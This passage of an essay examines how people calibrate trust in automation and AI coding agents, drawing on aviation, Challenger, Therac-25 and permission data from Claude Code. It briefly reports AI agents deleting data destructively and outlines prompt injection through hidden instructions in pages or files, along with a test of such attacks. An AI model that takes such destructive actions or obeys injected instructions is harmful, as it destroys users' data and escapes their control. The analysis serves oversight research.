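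They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve, and were almost as confident about these as about the ones they had fixed. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on resolved defects and 5.8 minutes on the others.

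In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task did not reveal this, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

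Rarity cannot explain these misses, because four of the six tasks contained a defect of some kind. The reviewers had to work out what might be wrong before they could look for it, whereas a radiologist searching for cancer already knows what to look for. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved about 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

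A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single success afterward may be enough to undo most of the extra care. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between.

The samples are very small. The 11 cases came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 40 percent. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8 to 75 percent. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, at 39 and 40 percent. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the two groups' successes total 13 of 35, while 40 percent would be 14. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

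### Approving less and interrupting more

Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored a reliable system less well as they gained experience with it. Anthropic's records of real users appear to show the opposite. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier republished, reports that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. But new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and this share also grows with experience.

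Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. That would be a sensible response to the problem with approval prompts, because people who aren't answering dozens of routine questions have more attention left for the few moments that matter.

Anthropic counted how often users interrupted an agent but not how many harmful actions they failed to interrupt, so the data can't show whether those users catch more of the rare, serious mistakes. People also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. Experienced users set more ambitious tasks, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that runs without approval also makes mistakes that an approval prompt might have stopped earlier. Interruptions could therefore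 become more frequent even if users noticed a smaller share of the errors.

Interrupting also works only if the harm happens slowly enough. Summer Yue had time to run to another computer, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

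## Losing trust after one unexplained error

An operator who stops a failing system, or discovers the failure too late, has to decide whether to keep using it. After the second dive on flight 72, Sullivan flew by hand until landing, although the fault would not have affected the second autopilot. Deciding whether giving up automation is prudent or a mistake takes some arithmetic.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "disuse" for the "neglect or underutilization of automation" and named false alarms as a common cause. "Underutilization" implies a right amount of use, so disuse more exactly means not using an automated system that would have done better than the alternative. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs is worth keeping if a person doing the same job fails once in 100, but not if the person fails once in 10,000.

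Disuse in this sense can still be reasonable. Sullivan had no means of knowing which computer was at fault.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. They also consider how specific trust is, since a person may trust one function of a machine but not another, or trust it only in some conditions. On flight 72, perfectly specific trust would have meant switching off one half of one data unit and relying on everything else.

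### How far one failure should move an estimate

Suppose a system completes 10,000 runs without a failure and then fails once. An observer who started with no idea of the failure rate, and considered every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, can use a formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

expected failure rate = (failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

Before the failure, this gives 1/10,002, or about 1 in 10,000. Afterwards, it gives 2/10,003, or about 2 in 10,000. The estimate has doubled, but the system is still very reliable. For the programmer whose agent's bad commands cost $50,000 each, a check is now worth $8 instead of $4. The increase is no reason to give up the agent unless a person could do the work with fewer than two failures in 10,000.

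The starting assumption makes a small difference. The Jeffreys prior, an alternative statisticians often use, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. With it, the failure triples the estimate, from 0.5 to 1.5 in 10,000.

The length of the record matters more. A first failure after only ten clean runs also roughly doubles the estimated chance of failure, but from 8 percent to 15 percent. A new user therefore has a better reason to stop using the system after a first failure than someone with years of clean runs.

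### When the system may have changed

Laplace's formula treats all the runs as coming from one unchanging system. After an unexplained failure, the operator has to consider that a part may have broken or somebody may have altered the software. The 10,000 clean runs would then show only how reliable the system was before the change.

Suppose the operator thought, before the failure, that there was a 1 percent chance that the system had deteriorated and now failed in 1 run out of 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A failure is 100 times as likely from the deteriorated system, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 100:

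odds of deterioration = 1/99 × 100 = 100/99

After the error, the probability that the system has deteriorated is about 50 percent. Each clean run then lowers the odds of deterioration by about 1 percent, because a deteriorated system completes 99 percent of its runs without error and a healthy one 99.99 percent. It takes about 460 clean runs in a row to bring the probability back to 1 percent.

| | Chance of deterioration | Expected failures per 10,000 runs | Value of one check |
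|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1% | 2 | $8 |
| Just after it | 50% | 51 | $203 |
| 100 clean runs later | 27% | 28 | $112 |
| 200 clean runs later | 12% | 13 | $52 |
| 463 clean runs later | 1% | 2 | $8 |

A single failure now raises the expected failure rate about 25-fold, whereas in the first calculation it only doubled the rate. If a person working by hand would make the same serious error once in 1,000 runs, the system has gone from five times better than the person to five times worse, so the operator should take over. After roughly 230 clean runs, the system would be the better choice again, but those runs have to happen where a failure does no harm, such as on a copy of the database. Suspending a system after an unexplained failure is therefore often right, but refusing to reinstate it after a long series of clean tests would usually be disuse.

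A second failure, even after 100 clean runs, would raise the chance of deterioration from 27 to 97 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the operator's initial estimate of a 1 percent chance that the system had deteriorated. If the estimate starts at 0.1 percent, one failure raises it to only 9 percent, and if it starts at 10 percent, one failure raises it to 92 percent. The most useful question after an unexplained failure may therefore be whether anyone has recently changed the system. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, engineers had replaced a sensor hours before the first faulty flight. The company behind an AI agent can also replace its model or harness without the user noticing.

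The calculation also assumes that a deteriorated system fails often enough for the deterioration to show. If its failure rate had risen only to 1 in 1,000, one failure would make deterioration 9 percent likely, but it would take about 2,560 clean runs to undo that small increase. The data unit on flight 72 was even harder to judge, because its second fault, in October 2008, came two years after its first. Anyone using a sensible calculation would have decided that the unit was sound long before the second fault.

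### What a clean record can show

A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which is called the rule of three.

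After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. One failure raises that limit only to 4.7 in 10,000, as long as the system has not changed. A user who has watched an agent complete 300 tasks without a failure can rule out little more than a failure rate above 1 percent.

The runs also have to resemble the ones to come, as Summer Yue's weeks with a small test inbox may not have done.

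In 1993, NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that the rule of three requires impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software, which must almost never fail. A common target for an aircraft's most critical functions is less than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by the rule of three takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running continuously. If programmers find and fix a fault during testing, the result is strictly speaking a new program, and the earlier hours no longer count in full.

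Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, but this also needs far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers make similar mistakes, and Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

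Confidence in a very reliable system must therefore rest mostly on the argument that its engineers know how the parts can fail and have provided for each case. An unexplained failure casts doubt on that argument. The dives on flight 72 barely changed the long record of the A330 and A340, but they showed that the designers had overlooked a way for bad data to reach the flight controls, and an operator might reasonably wonder what else they had overlooked.

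### Should an explanation make a difference?

An unexplained failure can justify a larger loss of trust than one the operator understands. An explanation may show that nothing has changed, or that the danger is limited to one part of the system or one kind of task. Without an explanation, the operator has to suspect everything the system does.

Understanding a failure justifies more trust only if it helps the operator recognise the dangerous cases or respond to them. An explanation can instead reveal that a system is worse than anyone thought. When investigators worked out that one faulty sensor could make the 737 MAX push its own nose down repeatedly, every aircraft of that type became suspect, including those that had never had a problem. People can also sometimes manage without an explanation, as the Qantas crew of December 2008 did once they had a procedure to follow.

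Experiments with simulated industrial plants suggest that operators respond similarly. Lee and See report, citing work by Neville Moray, Bonnie Muir and others, that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. Trust could even grow while a fault continued, if operators found a way to work around it. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they had known about the fault beforehand. An operator can easily correct for a pump that always delivers 10 percent too much without knowing why it does, so these experiments show that predictability protects trust. However, they don't separate the effect of predictability from the effect of understanding the cause.

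In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested whether explaining an automated aid's mistakes affects people's trust in it. Students used the aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they thought the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The researchers gave a general explanation that the aid looked for human-like shapes and could mistake the shading from a tree for one.

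Explaining why the aid made mistakes led people to trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation gave a reason for the mistakes but not how many to expect. People would have had good reason to trust the aid again if it rarely erred or if they could spot the misleading shadows.

This result is worrying for the oversight of AI agents, which produce an explanation whenever a user asks for one. If people react to an account like the PocketOS agent's the way Dzindolet's students reacted to the remark about shadows, a fluent explanation could restore trust without making the next failure less likely. This is a conjecture, because her experiments used a far simpler aid and the explanation came from the researchers. An explanation deserves more weight when it leads to a test. If somebody claims that an agent lost an instruction because a session grew too long, an engineer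 can run a long session and see whether it happens again.

### Trust after faults in a simulated plant

In a well-known series of experiments beginning in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how fast trust falls and returns. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust as they worked. They could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or take over by hand. The researchers introduced some faults that lasted a single trial and others that persisted.

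Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) describes how temporary and persistent faults both affected trust over several trials. Lee and See add that trust recovered gradually after a temporary fault. With a persistent fault, it kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. This pattern fits a simple equation in which trust moves a fixed fraction of the way to its new level on each trial, so most of the change comes early.

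Regaining trust gradually can be rational if the speed is right. In the calculation above, suspicion also shrinks by a fixed fraction with each clean run. The right speed depends on how often a damaged system would fail, which participants in these experiments had little way of knowing.

Trust didn't always return to its old level after the automation recovered. Lee and See suggest one reason is that an operator who takes over a pump by hand can no longer see how the automatic controller would have handled it. The 460 clean runs that might restore confidence never take place, or nobody observes them. A small difference in initial trust can then grow, because a person who leaves the automation on sees it work and trusts it more, while one who switches it off learns nothing new. This is less of a problem with automation that only gives advice, because people can still compare its advice with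 the outcome even when they don't follow it.

The operators tended to switch to manual control when their confidence in their own ability to run the system exceeded their trust in the machine. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning toward manual or automatic control accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. In a study of car navigation that Lee and See cite, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city might have been right to rely on the system less, because knowing the streets gave them a better alternative.

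Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study that Lee and See cite, researchers based the automation on the participants' own behaviour, and it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants were still more confident in themselves than in the automation.

When one controller in the plant developed a fault, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. According to Lee, they also checked automation they distrusted more often. Closer checking is often a better response to a failure than abandoning the system. Both responses are easier when people can tell which part has failed, which the crew of flight 72 could not do.

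The reasons for an operator's trust may also affect how well it survives. Muir and Moray found that trust in the plant's machinery rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of overall trust. Dependability here means consistent behavior, so an unexplained failure is evidence against it.

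### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people abandon a good machine too quickly comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could win money by betting on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was more accurate in every study, yet some participants still bet on the human, a choice the researchers called algorithm aversion.

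In the first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answers. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten new students or on their own. Two later studies used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers.

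People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The paper shows the choices only as a chart, but *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from the largest study, gives the counts:

| What participants had seen | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
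| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In this study, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 ranks and the participants' by 8.3. People who had seen their own larger errors were no less willing to bet on themselves. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Four of the studies included groups that had not seen the model perform. In three of them, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform.

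Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human's errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the largest study, people who had seen the model err still had more confidence in it than in themselves on average (3.3 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), but most of them bet on themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters also chose the human.

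This is good evidence that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than their own, but weaker evidence about rare failures, for which writers often cite it. The participants saw a model that was wrong, by a little or a lot, nearly every time, rather than one that failed once after thousands of successes. Its bonuses in the admissions study averaged $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means that it came within five percentiles of the truth for fewer than one student in five. Participants who had expected better were right to lower their opinion of the model. Their mistake was to conclude that they could do better themselves, which cost them about 40 cents. The errors were also easy to explain, because eight facts about a student aren't enough to predict a career.

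"Abandon" is a strong word for the result. In the largest study, 57 percent of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 43 percent of those who had, so seeing its errors changed the decision of about one person in seven.

Some errors reduce trust more than others. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. For some participants the aid failed only on difficult trials, while for others some or all of its failures were on trials a person would find easy. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult trials too, disagreed with it more, and did worse overall.

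If a person makes mistakes on easy tasks, we can usually infer that they would do badly on harder ones. A colleague who can't do simple sums probably can't do hard ones. But different tasks may be difficult for a machine, so an error that looks stupid to a person doesn't necessarily indicate how the machine will perform on harder cases. After an AI agent deletes the wrong storage volume, for example, its user may underrate it at tasks where it is still better than the alternative. Whether the user should tolerate the error is a separate question, since a mistake on an easy task can do as much harm as one on a hard task.

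### When people prefer the machine

A good deal of research finds the reverse of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. People moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. The results were similar for predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

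Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from Dietvorst's studies. When choosing what to base their bonus on, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement, and 66 percent chose it over their own. Some of the apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore come from people's high opinion of their own judgement. This would matter for operators, because their usual alternative to automation is to do the job by hand.

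The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make any errors, and in Dietvorst's control groups, too, people were at least as likely to choose the model as the human. People seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm at first, and less willing after they see it make a mistake. Their willingness may drop further if they expected it to be nearly perfect. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet's group in which people who expected a flawless aid stopped using it when it proved imperfect.

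Professional experience doesn't have a consistent effect on how much people rely on automation. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals made little use of advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when algorithmic advice was available. But in a study that Lee and See describe, pilots relied on automation more than students did, probably because the pilots were used to it. An expert who has worked with a system for years differs from one who first uses it in an experiment.

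People do not always judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. In an experiment for *The dynamics of trust*, operators of a simulated plant could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, but was in fact the same controller. Lee and See report that trust dropped quickly in both cases when performance declined. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after they had seen it err. No one has a settled account of which tasks lead people to judge machines more harshly.

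There is still little evidence on this point about language models. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and varied whether the answers were attributed to human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to humans. The literature she reviews is mixed, and includes an experiment in which investors cared about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm. However, her participants judged separate answers rather than working with a chatbot for weeks and then seeing it do something inexplicable. The study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to that situation, and tentatively found that the extra care people take after a visible failure can fade after one success.

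People can also miss a real decline. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training they learned how reliable the aid was. They then did 100 more inspections and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse. Its accuracy had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points in some scenarios and stayed the same in others.

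If the aid started at 90 percent, it had to drop by 4.6 points before a typical participant was as likely as not to report a decline within the 100 inspections. If it started at 75 percent, a drop of 2.5 points was enough. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as chance. That fits the research on complacency, but people with the better aid also made fewer false reports. According to the fitted curves, they reported a decline about 9 percent of the time when nothing had changed, compared with 31 percent for people with the less reliable aid. People who started with the less reliable aid were therefore more likely to report a decline whether or not there was one.

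Detecting a change in reliability was also much harder for the participants than it would be for the operator of a nearly perfect system. When an aid's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, an error becomes only 1.5 times as likely, so one more error is weak evidence of a change. When the failure rate goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a failure becomes 100 times as likely. The more reliable a system has been, the more its operators can learn from a single failure about whether it has changed, and the less practice they have had in reacting to one.

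After an unexplained error, operators can still rely on a system in part. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment to a forecast can do only limited harm. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to remove its permission to delete things while it continues its other work. That keeps most of the benefit and lets the user see from further runs whether the failure was a one-off. It doesn't help if the next failure comes from a part of the system that nobody suspected.

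## Normalization of deviance

A user who takes away an agent's permission to delete things after an unexplained error is treating the error as a warning. Groups sometimes discuss such an error, decide they can live with it, and after enough repetitions stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with a known fault in its boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

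### How damage became acceptable

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn on a ring meant that the design was not working. Burns appeared from the second flight onwards, and each time engineers found a technical reason to keep flying.

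| Flight | What engineers found | Why they thought it safe to continue |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A burn 0.053 inches deep in a first ring | Holes in the protective putty had let gas through, and better putty might prevent this |
| February 1984 | Burns in two joints | A burn could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in several joints, and heat on a backup ring | The backup should hold even if damaged |
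| April 1985 | A first ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and a backup that lost 0.032 | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and a stronger test would catch it |

In every row, an anomaly appears, engineers argue that it is acceptable, the next flight returns safely, and the damage becomes part of the baseline for judging later flights. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how a decision that ends well sets a precedent for the next one. NASA's standard moved in steps from no contact with hot gas, to limited burning of the first ring, to loss of the first ring as long as its backup held, so nobody had to propose the whole change at once.

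Some of the arguments were weak even at the time. The 1984 calculation left a margin of only 0.005 inches. Relying on the backup contradicted NASA's own warning, in its list of critical parts since 1980, that the backup might not seal once pressure bent the joint. In December 1982 NASA had reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup. The April 1985 burn was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, explained that the maximum applied only if the first ring sealed. He placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

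The stronger leak test also did harm, because its higher air pressure blew holes in the putty. As NASA raised the pressure in two stages, the share of flights with ring damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission that they had known about this effect. They accepted more frequent damage in return for a better check that the rings were in place.

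Vaughan explains why competent engineers could find the pattern of damage reassuring. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked. New kinds of damage seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to repeat. Engineers came to see recurring damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

The safe returns were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are still consistent with a loss rate of about one in eight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100 while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He also objected to a claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three", which was based on gas having burned only a third as deep as the cut that made a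 ring fail in a test. He wrote that if a bridge is meant to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor.

### Seen, discussed and approved

NASA's engineers measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch, tracked it and presented it at formal reviews, whereas complacent operators fail to check their instruments. More checking of the same kind would not have helped, because the same people would have found the new measurements acceptable too.

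Normalization of deviance also differs from ordinary rule-breaking, in which a person knowingly ignores a rule. Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book reports that she concluded no rules were broken and that the launch decision came from conforming to norms. Staff believed that by following every procedure they had done all they could for safety. The senior officials who might have stopped them relied on the project's own analysis, so they carried its earlier judgment forward at each review.

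The Commission's account shows that people did break some rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, but Mulloy's constraint apparently never got there. The 1981 burn was also missing from the problem-tracking system. These lapses don't explain why engineers who reported the damage also judged it acceptable.

Popular accounts often omit this distinction. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises the idea as organisations ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards, getting away with it, and building that attitude into their culture. An organisation that took only this lesson would enforce its procedures more strictly, which does little good if the procedures themselves allow the risk.

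### The Therac-25

Frequent harmless faults can also hide a rare dangerous one from the operator. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays, overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. *The Operator Interface* describes how the machine handled errors. A "treatment suspend" required a full reset, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could continue up to five times by pressing one key, P. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

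A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. At another clinic, an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. Technicians or the hospital physicist would get the machine working again, and most of the malfunction messages had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

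*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. A man was due to receive 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. It had often stopped before, causing nothing worse than a delay, so she pressed P to proceed, and it stopped again with the same message.

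The patient felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the operator resumed the treatment. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident.

The reading was low because the radiation had exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that the code meant the dose was either too high or too low. The same message could therefore indicate a harmless fault or a lethal one, and the operator's experience suggested the harmless one.

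AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same code. This patient died within three weeks. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use, and he and the operator repeated her keystrokes until the fault returned. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made in that time, so a practised typist was more likely to trigger an overdose than a beginner.

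Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 stops. Ten display code 54, and two of those ten are the only stops that follow an overdose. An operator who treats all stops alike would put the chance of an overdose at one in 5,000 each time. After code 54 the chance is actually one in five, and an operator who knew that would never press P. The Therac-25 concealed this difference by letting operators press P in both cases. Real clinics may not have kept the counts needed to notice it, and operators had little reason to keep them for codes that nobody had explained.

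The Therac-25 fits Vaughan's concept only in part. Operators had grown used to the stops, as doctors grow used to alerts they keep overriding, but there is no evidence that they had ever seen a brief pause as a sign of danger. AECL denied the warnings it received. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that no malfunction could have caused a patient's burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it had already modified the hospital's machine because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

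An older model, the Therac-20, is a better example of an accepted anomaly. Ever since a teaching centre in Chicago had acquired one, it had blown fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students arrived, and then not for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries set off the same software bug. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits stopped the beam, so the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection.

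### Reading a near miss as a success

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people learn from such events. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different, although luck had helped decide the outcome.

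In a second set of experiments, participants made daily operating decisions for a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, two groups in one experiment received the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager can therefore know the correct probability of failure and still take more risk after near misses.

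Whether it is a mistake to feel safer after a near miss depends on what the near miss reveals. Suppose a design has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. A flawed design has trouble on 50 percent of its missions, and a sound one on 1 percent. Half of all troubled missions end in disaster.

| What the manager records | Chance that the design is flawed | Chance of disaster on the next mission |
|---|---|---|
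| Nothing yet | 10% | 3.0% |
| "The mission returned safely" | 8% | 2.4% |
| "It ran into trouble and luck saved it" | 85% | 21% |

The last two rows can describe the same mission. A manager who records only the outcome becomes slightly more confident, while one who records the trouble raises the estimated risk sevenfold. The result would differ if a safety device had saved the mission, because the event would then also be evidence that the device works.

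In experiments too, the description people are given affects how much risk they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risk when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened.

Near misses on the road seem to make people more careful. Using data from a mobile phone app, Shum and Xin (2022, *Time-Varying Risk Aversion*) found that drivers drove about 13 kilometres less and cut their highway use by 43 percent after a near-miss accident. Drivers may have reacted differently from the booster engineers because narrowly avoiding a crash is frightening, while the engineers were measuring a burnt ring weeks after the booster landed. Dillon and Tinsley's results are consistent with this explanation because they depended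 on how dangerous a situation felt, but no study has compared the two settings directly.

### Loosening an agent's permissions

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses the term for gradual, systemic over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents. He argues that models are unreliable, so controls outside the model have to limit what it can do. He says companies instead mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

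Over-reliance alone is closer to complacency than to normalization of deviance. Rehberger's argument fits Vaughan's concept better where he points out that AI companies publish warnings about these weaknesses and release the products anyway. That resembles a NASA waiver, because the people responsible have documented the problem and accepted it.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable if somebody has measured it. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 hidden-instruction scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated check on. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09 percent succeeded. These rates are low, but the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, and a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. The test also covered only hidden instructions, and none of the three deletions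 in 2025 and 2026 involved an attacker.

Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, show how far users have loosened their controls. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

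Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user may have allowed all Python programs after watching the agent run a few harmless scripts.

The growth figure counts people who have ever created a rule, so it can rise because they have used the product for longer, even if nobody is becoming less cautious. The figures also don't show whether users had seen an agent overstep before they loosened its permissions. If they hadn't, there was no deviance to normalise. The following evidence would help to separate drift from a sensible response to a reliable tool.

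| Evidence | Suggests drift | Suggests a reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Events before the change | The team saw oversteps and tolerated them | The team counted many tasks and found none |
| Scope of the new permission | Nearly anything the agent might do | The kinds of action the team has observed |
| What a bad action could reach | Live data, or the only copy | A disposable copy, with backups elsewhere |
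| After a failure | The permission stays | The team withdraws it until tests come back clean |

Broad rules for Python look like drift according to the second row of the table, because they cover far more than any user has watched the agent do. Anthropic's data include nothing on the other three rows. A developer who turns off all approval prompts inside a disposable virtual machine may be taking less risk than one who approves each command on a live server.

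### The problem of hindsight

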